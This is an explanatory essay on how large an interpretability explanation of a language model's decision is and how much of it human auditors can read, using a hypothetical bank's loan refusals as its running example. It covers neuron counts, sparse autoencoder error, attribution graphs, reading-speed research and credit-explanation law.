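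In all four families of dense models, the necessary share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the larger models needed more neurons:

| Family | Size in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
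| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest but keeps a share only a little over half as large, which explains the twentyfold increase in the number kept. In every family, the number of neurons grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Factors other than size also matter, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needed more neurons than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

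For one token in the largest Gemma 3 model, it takes about a million bits to identify which 286,000 of the 1.33 million neurons to keep, and another two million to record the strength of each with 7 bits. At 24,000 bits to the page, that is about 125 pages, compared with fewer than six for the smallest model. Neither total includes descriptions of what the neurons do. Reading 286,000 descriptions at ten seconds each would take more than a month without a break.

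Goodfire's 92.2% figure covers only the experts that the router chooses. inneratom-ai found that the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the always-on expert is included. A procedure that ranks all the neurons together needs 12% to stay within the same limit on loss.

Some of the apparent clarity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also come from the router. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialize in law partly because they receive little else. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the input token.

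The study's evidence does not fully support its title. The study measured how many neurons a model needs, whereas Cammarata mainly claimed that most neurons have one function. The study's finding and Cammarata's claim can both be true of the same model. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90% figure.

Some of the increase may also come from how the study set its limit, which allows a model's loss to rise by 2.9%. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise. A model with a loss of 3 is allowed a rise of 0.087, but one with a loss of 2 is allowed only 0.058. The larger model has to keep more neurons to stay within this stricter limit. This probably does not explain a twentyfold increase, but it makes the exact growth rate uncertain.

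### Readable parts and a readable whole

An auditor rarely needs all 286,000 neurons. Together they preserve the model's predictions in general, including its grammar, its style and the probabilities of words it didn't choose. The method also keeps some neurons because they fire strongly, whether or not they affect the decision. An auditor who asks why a model wrote "Reject" instead of "Approve" can ignore every neuron that supports the two words equally.

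Restricting the question in this way can make the explanation much smaller. In November 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, traced circuits by estimating how much each neuron affected a chosen output. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model used a singular or plural verb. Transluce also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state. Inneratom-ai credits this work with showing that neuron circuits can be both sparse and faithful.

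A person could read 100 short descriptions in under 20 minutes. But choosing between "is" and "are" is far simpler than deciding on a loan, and controlling an output does not require accounting for everything that contributed to it. Nobody in this dispute has measured how many neurons it takes to explain a decision that follows several paragraphs of reasoning.

A small circuit of readable neurons can still be hard to understand as a whole. Suppose one neuron detects a short credit history, another detects heavy use of existing credit, and a third fires only when both are active. Each has a simple description, but a list of the three would not show that the third depends on the other two, so the explanation also has to include which neurons interact. Working directly with neurons makes these connections easier to examine, though. In a reply on *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), J Bostock points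 out that researchers could trace circuits in the original network without training extra networks to stand in for its layers.

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small language models trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of a set of simple programming tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. People could follow some of them from beginning to end, including the connections.

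These models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. By comparison, the largest model in inneratom-ai's study has 35 billion parameters.

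## What is left over when a model's activity has been explained

A complete record of a network's neurons omits nothing that they computed, even if nobody has time to read it. A sparse autoencoder describes the same activity with features that are usually easier to understand, but the description is only approximate. If x is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token, then

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + e

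Each d is a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature in the dictionary, and the f in front of it is how strongly that feature is active. On any given token, almost all the f's are zero. The b is a constant, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of the activity that the features don't reproduce. Training reduces e while keeping few features active.

Researchers measure the error in two main ways. One compares it with how much the activity varies from token to token:

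unexplained variance = average of |e|² ÷ average of |x − mean of x|²

Here |e|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in e. If the result is 0.1, the features account for 90% of the variation.

The other way is to replace the original activity with the reconstruction, let the model finish its computation, and see how much its loss rises. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports this as a percentage of loss recovered. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that outputs only zeros scores 0%. This scale can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because setting one layer's activity to zero may make the model predict very badly. If zeros raised the loss from 2 to 12, an autoencoder that recovered 98% would still leave the loss at 2.2, which is 10% higher than normal.

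In 2024, researchers at OpenAI expressed the rise in loss as an equivalent reduction in training compute. When they ran GPT-4 on reconstructions of its activity from an autoencoder with 16 million features, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. GPT-4 and the autoencoder are now old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

### How a small error can reverse a decision

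Both measures are averages, but an auditor cares about one decision. Suppose a layer produces 1,000 numbers per token, each with a variance of 1, and an autoencoder explains 99% of the total variance. The squared error per token then averages 10, so a typical error has a length of √10, or about 3.2.

Suppose also that the model approves a loan whenever the activity in one particular direction is above zero, and that for this applicant it is 2. If the error is spread evenly over all 1,000 directions, it changes that value by only about 0.1, and the reconstruction still leads to an approval. But if the whole error lies in that direction, the reconstruction can give 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, which leads to a refusal, even though the autoencoder's score is still 99%.

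The hidden gaps can be much larger in real models. Many models produce a few very large values that depend little on the input, and these can dominate the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction held about 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. Most of what distinguishes one loan application from another would presumably lie in those other directions.

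### What the errors have in common

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict each error from the model's activity. They used activity from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on about 247,000 tokens. They fitted linear formulas, which multiply each number in the activity by a fixed weight and add up the results, on some of the tokens and tested them on others.

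The formulas predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. The figures ranged across autoencoders from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its size.

Predicting half of the vector is limited evidence of what the error contains, because if an autoencoder ignores certain directions, a linear formula can copy whatever lies in them, whether unlearned features or random noise. The result for size is more informative. Engels and colleagues reason that when a vector is a sum of nearly independent features, a linear formula should be able to predict its squared length. Plain random noise would not usually have this property. So at least part of the error probably consists of features that the dictionary has not learned, such as the London boroughs missing from Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

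Larger autoencoders made smaller errors, but mostly on the same tokens. Multiplying a small autoencoder's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger one's error well. An auditor therefore can't assume that a larger autoencoder will make a difficult application easy to explain. However, the auditor can use a small autoencoder to predict which inputs a larger one will handle badly.

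Engels and colleagues then split the error into a linear part, which their formula could predict, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers they examined, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew, as expected if it contains features still to be learned. The nonlinear part hardly changed when the number of active features stayed the same. If that trend continues, enlarging the dictionary will never remove the nonlinear part.

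The two parts also seem to contain different things. The size of the nonlinear part was harder to predict from the activity than the size of the linear part. When the researchers trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are small, and they were measured on the errors of a single autoencoder.

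Choosing the active features more carefully reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Features from the components just before the layer predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part. Allowing more features to be active at once shrank it but made the explanation longer. Some of the remainder therefore results from keeping the explanation short and is not a fixed property of the model.

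### Tracing one word

An autoencoder describes a model's activity at one point. To explain a decision, researchers also need to know how the features influenced each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which are diagrams of these influences for a single output. In one of the paper's examples, a small 18-layer research model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

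The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's perceptron layers. Each of its features reads the activity at one layer and helps reproduce what the perceptrons add at that layer and all later ones. The largest version had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. With this transcoder in place of the perceptrons, the model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's on only half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

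A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time can't explain the model's decisions, so the researchers corrected it for each prompt. They added an error node at every layer and token to supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the model only because the error nodes make up the difference, so the matching output isn't evidence that the features are right.

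The graph's arrows show how much each feature, word or error node directly raised or lowered the activity of later features and the output. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a reader tracing the computation backwards has to stop there.

The graph for "DAG" shows three main paths, in which features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and these support "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts and forms, but the researchers grouped them by hand because only the initial D matters here. To test the graph, they reversed the activity of the "Digital" and "Analytics" groups in the model. Each change weakened a later group for writing "DA", as expected from the graph. The word "National" had little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns,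 which the method copies without explaining.

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A pruning program therefore keeps only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained. For another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show how completeness falls as the graph gets smaller:

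| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from features and words instead of errors, with important nodes weighted more heavily. Pruned nodes count as errors. At ten seconds each, reading 55 labels takes about nine minutes and reading 236 takes almost 40, not counting time spent on the arrows between them.

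A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only paths that run from the prompt to the output without passing through any error. If 80% of the influence at each step comes from features, only 64% avoids error over two steps and 51% over three. The 10-million-feature transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61 before pruning.

Neither score measures everything that an explanation leaves out. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph attributed this to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because the crucial step was in the attention patterns. An auditor could see a high completeness score on such a graph and still not learn why the model chose that answer.

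### How often the graphs give an answer

In their companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". This figure is their impression of prompts they chose themselves. They did not define satisfying insight and called the rate difficult to quantify, so the figure is not an estimate of what share of loan decisions an auditor could explain.

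Even the successful explanations were partial. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a faithful description apparently needed "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, they found features for the planned rhyme in about half of the poems. In the others, they could not tell whether Claude had written without a plan or the transcoder had failed to capture it.

More of the activity also went unexplained in a larger model. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, three times as many as the largest one for the small research model, and about 235 were active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

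No later study gives a rate that could replace the figure of one quarter. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features in graphs for Gemma 2 2B. The language model found the middle step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. But researchers already knew that graphs work well on this task, and the same method gave labels too coarse to show how Gemma does arithmetic.

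Patel and colleagues also made graphs for 1,000 excerpts from Wikipedia. A language model picked the ten most promising, and the researchers judged two of those interesting. Nobody reviewed the other 990 by hand, and an accurate explanation may be dull, so those graphs were not necessarily failures.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied cases that an auditor might care about more, collecting 57 mistakes that Qwen3 models made in following instructions, writing code and solving mathematics problems. It analysed detailed graphs for 23 of them. The shapes of the graphs did not separate the mistakes into distinct types, so an auditor would probably still have to examine each mistake individually.

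Several newer transcoders have scores for how much their graphs capture. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, with 360 active features per token. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.8 and 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These studies and Anthropic's used different models and prompts, so comparing their scores does not show whether the unexplained share is shrinking. To find out, researchers would have to apply old and new tools to the same large model.

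In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reviewed their experience with attribution graphs. Among other limitations, they reported that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

### Noise, a poor tool or missing computation

Researchers disagree about what the unexplained activity is. Some of it may be noise that doesn't affect the model's decisions. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers noticed that their autoencoders' errors seemed to level off above zero as the dictionaries grew. They speculated that part of the activity, such as random noise, is too dense for a few features to describe.

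For a single decision, an auditor can test whether the unexplained part of the model's activity is only noise by removing it, or by replacing it several times with random changes of the same size. If it is only noise, the decision should stay the same.

Tests of this kind have mostly gone against the noise theory. When Engels and colleagues put back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the nonlinear part also contributed to the model's performance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes circuits made of autoencoder features whose interpreted versions had a faithfulness of only 0.21, on a scale where 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Removing the error nodes, which hold the unexplained activity, severely disrupted the model, so the interpreted part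 could not work on its own.

An earlier experiment found that replacing a model's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss more than random changes of the same size did. According to Engels and colleagues, this difference disappeared when later researchers replaced the random changes with changes that pointed from one real activation toward another. Models may be more sensitive to changes that resemble their normal activity, as the reconstruction errors do. All these results are averages over many tokens, so the part the autoencoder misses could still be irrelevant to a particular loan decision.

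The second possibility is that the remainder comes from the tool's limitations. Researchers can test this by changing the tool, keeping the model and input the same, and seeing whether the remainder shrinks. Changing the tool does remove some of it. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for separate transcoders for each layer with the same total number of features.

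Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training their autoencoder and added it back afterwards. With the same number of active features, this reduced the error in the other directions by 33.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. Even after this correction for a known defect, a substantial share of the variance remained unexplained.

Tools can also make a simple computation look complicated. Attribution graphs of addition show many separate entries from an addition table instead of the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. The August 2025 review attributes this to transcoder training, which preserves information about the numbers but can "shatter" their geometry. An auditor who saw only the graph could mistake a compact method for a long list of special cases.

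One way to avoid reconstruction error is to trace circuits in the model's own neurons instead of a dictionary's features, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does. A circuit of neurons still leaves out the rest of the model's neurons, but researchers know which ones they omitted and can switch them back on.

The remainder may also contain computation that matters to the decision. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active just before the answer, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. The prompt was unlike ordinary text, so the transcoder was likely to reproduce the model's activity poorly. Audits often concern unusual inputs, where this kind of failure is most likely.

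To test whether an explanation of a loan decision leaves out computation, an auditor could run the model on two applications that differ only in a sentence about religion, then move the remainder, the activity that the features don't explain, from one run into the other. If the decision changes, the remainder carries information about religion that affects the outcome, and an explanation based on features alone would miss it. If the decision stays the same, the result is less certain, because the features may carry the same information. The swap also creates a combination of activity that the model might never produce on its own, so the auditor should repeat it with many pairs of applications.

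All three possibilities can be true at once, each of a different part of the remainder. Lindsey and colleagues raised the third as a concern for safety audits, warning of "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss important computation. They said that finding no problem should therefore provide only modest reassurance.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

An explanation that leaves little of a model's activity unexplained may still be wrong. In a paper on "dead salmons", Méloux and colleagues warn that explanations of random networks can be convincing, and they demonstrate the problem with BERT, a 2018 language model. They gave all its weights random values, so it had learned nothing, then ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Many patterns in its activity still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better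 than chance.

Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with words like "terrible". The information came from the sentences, and the probe interpreted it. Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove the false ones in this example. Probe results are harder to correct, because a probe's accuracy can be well above chance but not much higher than it would be on a random network.

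One remedy is to run the same analysis on randomized copies of the network. If the trained network scores higher than all of 20 random copies, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under 5%. When Méloux and colleagues applied such a test to probes, it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The test requires little enough computation to use on large models, since some versions only rotate the activity or randomize one block of layers. But passing it shows only that training made a difference, so an explanation can pass and still describe the wrong mechanism.

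Attribution graphs describe the replacement model, so they also have to be checked against the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In one example, a graph made with separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through several layers. A graph made with cross-layer transcoders reduced this to a single early step. The second graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the model if the features really do reinforce each other across layers.

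### Several explanations for one network

Sometimes many explanations fit a network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer every time without the rest of the network.

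They also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways of computing the answer and looking for each in the network:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. To see whether the network followed one of them, the researchers matched each step to a group of neurons, changed those neurons, and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed with perfect scores, and the researchers found a total of 159 perfect ways to match them to the network's neurons.

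A six-neuron network is an extreme case. In larger networks, researchers can intervene in more places to tell explanations apart, but there are also many more candidate explanations. Preferring the simplest one doesn't always help, since several can be equally simple.

Autoencoders for real language models have a similar problem. Delisle and Tan trained several on the same model, changing only the random starting point. For GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the loss had no counterpart in a second autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. An auditor who looked only at the most important features could get a different explanation from each autoencoder.

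Much of this instability came from the dominant direction, which an autoencoder can assemble from many different sets of features. A small penalty on the strength of active features raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9%. The reconstruction error changed by less than 1%, so an auditor could not have used it to choose between the stable and unstable dictionaries. In the models where Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction instead, the most important features also became far more stable, but only 44% to 68% of all features reappeared.

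Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report every explanation that fits the evidence instead of picking one. An auditor may not need to choose between them. If ten explanations of a loan refusal fit the evidence and none involves the applicant's religion, the auditor can rule out religion as a factor without knowing which explanation is correct, provided the search did not miss one that does involve it. If one of the ten involves religion, the auditor needs an experiment whose result would depend on which explanation is correct, such as changing the activity that represents religion and checking whether the model still refuses the loan.

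## How much explanation a person can take in

An auditor who has a faithful explanation still has to read and judge it, and an organisation can pay for only so much of this work. Oversight bandwidth is the product of three quantities:

oversight bandwidth = reviewers × hours per reviewer × words read and checked per hour

Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loans a week and has five reviewers, who each spend 30 hours a week on explanations. That allows nine minutes per refusal. If checking an explanation takes twice as long as reading it, the reviewer has three minutes to read, or about 700 words at an average speed. If the explanations are twice that length, the bank needs ten reviewers.

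Hiring more people doesn't help when an explanation is too complicated for any one of them. Five reviewers could each read a fifth of it, but if a fact in the first part matters only in combination with a fact in the fourth, none of them would notice.

### Limits on reading and memory

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, and most fall between 175 and 300, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Training cannot raise reading speed very far. Brysbaert cites a review that found speeds above 1,000 words a minute impossible without a severe loss of understanding.

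Auditors probably read more slowly than average, because they are looking for something wrong. In one older test, students read college-level passages of about 52 words and marked an out-of-place word near the end of each. Students tested in 1928 read 154 words a minute, and those tested in 1978 read 130.

The limit can also be measured in bits. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist, for example, makes ten keystrokes a second, and each letter carries about one bit because English is so predictable. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, while one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that such figures count only distinctions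 that change the outcome of a task, so they include which key a typist presses but not how hard.

Zheng and Meister's own table lists a higher rate for reading, 28 to 45 bits per second. At that rate, it would take 19 to 30 hours to read the three million bits needed to list the active neurons and their strengths for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model, compared with 83 hours at 10 bits per second. In practice it would take longer, because people rely on predictability and an efficient code has no predictable parts. Expert typists, for example, slow down sharply when typing random characters. The rates also don't indicate how long it takes to judge an explanation, because a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" is a single bit however much thought goes into it.

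Memory also limits how much of an explanation a person can take in. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that people can hold an average of about four chunks, or meaningful groups of items, in mind, fewer than the roughly seven items in George Miller's 1956 estimate, which psychologists often repeat. The number is still disputed. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare a limit of four units with one of seven. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a rival theory with no fixed number, in which people remember each item less precisely as the number of items grows.

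An auditor who keeps notes may be able to follow an explanation with fifty parts. Limited working memory matters most when the auditor has to consider several parts together. If a refusal depended on how eight facts interacted, an auditor could read all eight in seconds and still not be able to tell whether together they justified the refusal.

### Two hundred hours for one token

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly intact. If each neuron has a ten-word description, the time needed to read them all is

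286,000 × 10 ÷ 238 ≈ 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours

Reading the descriptions for one token would take five working weeks. It would take 159 hours at a faster 300 words a minute, and 367 hours at 130 words a minute, the speed of the students who were looking for errors. The calculation treats the descriptions as ordinary prose, but a list of unrelated phrases is harder to read.

There are three good objections to this calculation. Most of the neurons probably contribute little to the choice to approve or refuse a loan. Neurons that do similar work can share a description, as when Anthropic's researchers grouped three features for the word "digital". And the same neurons are active on many tokens, so a reader would not have to relearn each description every time.

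The first two objections can reduce the time enormously, depending on how many neurons matter and how well they group:

| Neurons that matter to the decision | Read one by one | Read in groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All 286,000 | 200 hours | 10 hours |
| 10% | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| 1% | 2 hours | 6 minutes |

If the most favourable figures are right, each token involves 143 groups of neurons. A refusal with its written reasoning might be 300 tokens long. If nine-tenths of the groups on each new token are already familiar, the reader meets about 4,400 different groups, and reading their descriptions takes about three hours. That is far less than the 60,000 hours needed at 200 hours per token, but it is still about sixty times as long as the bank's reviewers have for reading.

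These percentages are assumptions that nobody has measured for a loan decision. Some may be too pessimistic. Transluce needed only about 100 neurons to control whether a verb was singular or plural, and a reviewer who had studied a few hundred refusals would already know most of the groups in the next one. But the three hours cover only new descriptions. They leave no time to note which familiar groups were active or consider how groups affect one another, and 143 groups form more than 10,000 pairs.

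### Experiments on longer explanations

The calculation treats every word as equally demanding. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They invented a system that recommended food or medicine to aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a list of rules. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy, or if the alien was calm.

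The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation against the rules, or say whether changing one fact would change the answer. Across the experiments, the rules varied in number and length, in how often they repeated the same conditions, and in how many new concepts (named combinations of conditions) they introduced.

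Each additional concept in an explanation added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each line added about one second. Repeating conditions made no reliable difference. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about what would happen if a fact changed than to predict a recommendation, and they got more of those questions wrong. Auditors often ask this kind of question, for example when they check whether an applicant would still have been refused if they had belonged to a different religion.

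People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions than when they named it and defined it separately. One might expect names to make the rules easier to follow, but Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made them harder to scan.

More complex explanations did not make people significantly less accurate in this study. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and think that people therefore took longer when they had difficulty. A bank reviewer with a fixed nine minutes per case can't take extra time. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, a study of 1,000 people, did find that accuracy fell as participants had to follow more operations.

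A person can follow an explanation correctly and still miss that a decision is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw the model's formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

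People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow the model's advice more closely than others did, though doing so would have improved their price estimates for typical apartments. Everyone then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not.

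Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In three of the four experiments, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model. The exception was an experiment in which participants estimated every price before they saw the model. In the final experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

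These participants were members of the public paid a few dollars, and a professional auditor might have been more alert. But the formula that distracted them contained only two factors, and any explanation of a language model's decision is likely to have far more. The results also suggest two cheap precautions for a bank: reviewers could judge an application before reading the explanation, and a program could flag unusual applications for them.

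Longer explanations have some advantages. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study of a recommendation system in which people needed complete explanations to understand accurately how it worked. They also cite a 2015 study of a medical system in which very detailed explanations increased users' trust but led them to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this but reduced trust. An auditor needs enough detail to find a fault, but should not treat the amount of detail as evidence that the decision is sound.

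### What the law asks for

The law on automated decisions is mainly concerned with the person affected by the decision, who has less time and training than an auditor. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The credit-scoring company had told her that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. Its information suggested that her credit was very good, but the refusal was based on a score that indicated the opposite. The explanation was easy to read but apparently did not describe the actual decision.

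An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted the company to disclose much more, including its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice required a concise and intelligible explanation, which a formula alone would not provide. It also ruled that a company must still explain its decisions when its system is complex. A company therefore can't use its model's complexity to justify a three-hour explanation or a refusal to explain.

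Under the judgment, a court may find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. "With an income €200 a month higher, you would have passed" is eleven words long whatever the size of the model, and the company can check it by running the model again. The customer also does not have to work out the answer to a what-if question, which Lage and colleagues found especially hard for people. According to the judgment, the explanation should enable the person to express a view on the decision and contest it. The customer could contest this decision by showing that her income was higher, but the explanation would not tell her whether the company had also used her address or sex.

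American rules don't fix the number of reasons a lender must give for refusing a loan, but the CFPB, in its official interpretation, considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Cowan also estimates that people can hold four chunks in mind, though the interpretation doesn't cite any psychology. Under the interpretation, a lender can choose the reasons by, for example, comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, then reporting the factors with the biggest shortfalls. This works well only if a few shortfalls are much larger than the rest. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes to the wider regulation that took effect in July 2026, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal.

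The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The interpretation's example, "age of automobile", is quick to read, but an applicant may have no idea why an old car should count against her.

### Long explanations and unfamiliar ones

A reader can struggle with an explanation because it is long or because it uses ideas the reader doesn't have. More reviewers or more hours can solve the problem of length, but they help with unfamiliar ideas only if somebody can teach those ideas. For example, the formula that small networks use for clock arithmetic fits on one line, but a person who has never studied trigonometry will understand it no better after an hour than after a minute.

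The physicist Mario Krenn, of the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of an excerpt from a book by Grace Huckins. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but he thinks that tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into manageable chunks. That would help with solutions that are merely long, but it would help with unfamiliar ones only if people already understood the ideas in each chunk or could learn them.

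Some evidence suggests that people can learn ideas from a machine. Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher, had chess grandmasters study concepts taken from AlphaZero, the company's chess program. The grandmasters learned by solving puzzles based on board positions, without a verbal explanation. Newsroom America reports that their performance on the puzzles improved and that their comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves. It is difficult to judge how complete that understanding was.

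The grandmasters already knew a lot about chess, so their success doesn't show that a novice could learn the same concepts, or that experts could learn every concept a machine uses. A grandmaster can also solve a puzzle without being able to say exactly why the move is good, but an auditor who approves a refusal has to give reasons that other people can check. According to the article, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A bank could come closer, because it can run its model as often as it likes. It could show reviewers pairs of applications, ask which one in each pair the model will refuse, and then tell them the answer.

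Once reviewers have learned a concept, later explanations can be shorter. Suppose a loan model treats people differently if their income comes in a few large payments each year, their yearly total is steady, and their spending rises and falls with the payments. Describing this pattern might take 30 words every time. A reviewer who has learned to call such people "seasonal earners" needs only two, which saves about seven seconds per explanation. The concept saves time overall once

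number of explanations > time to learn the concept ÷ time saved per explanation

If it takes an hour to learn, the reviewer recovers that hour after about 510 explanations. A reviewer who sees 200 refusals a week, a quarter of them involving seasonal earners, would reach that number in just over ten weeks.

Participants in the alien experiments met a different alien in every question, and a named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so they had to learn the concept but had almost no chance to benefit from it. The results are therefore better evidence of how a new reviewer copes in the first week than of how an experienced one works.

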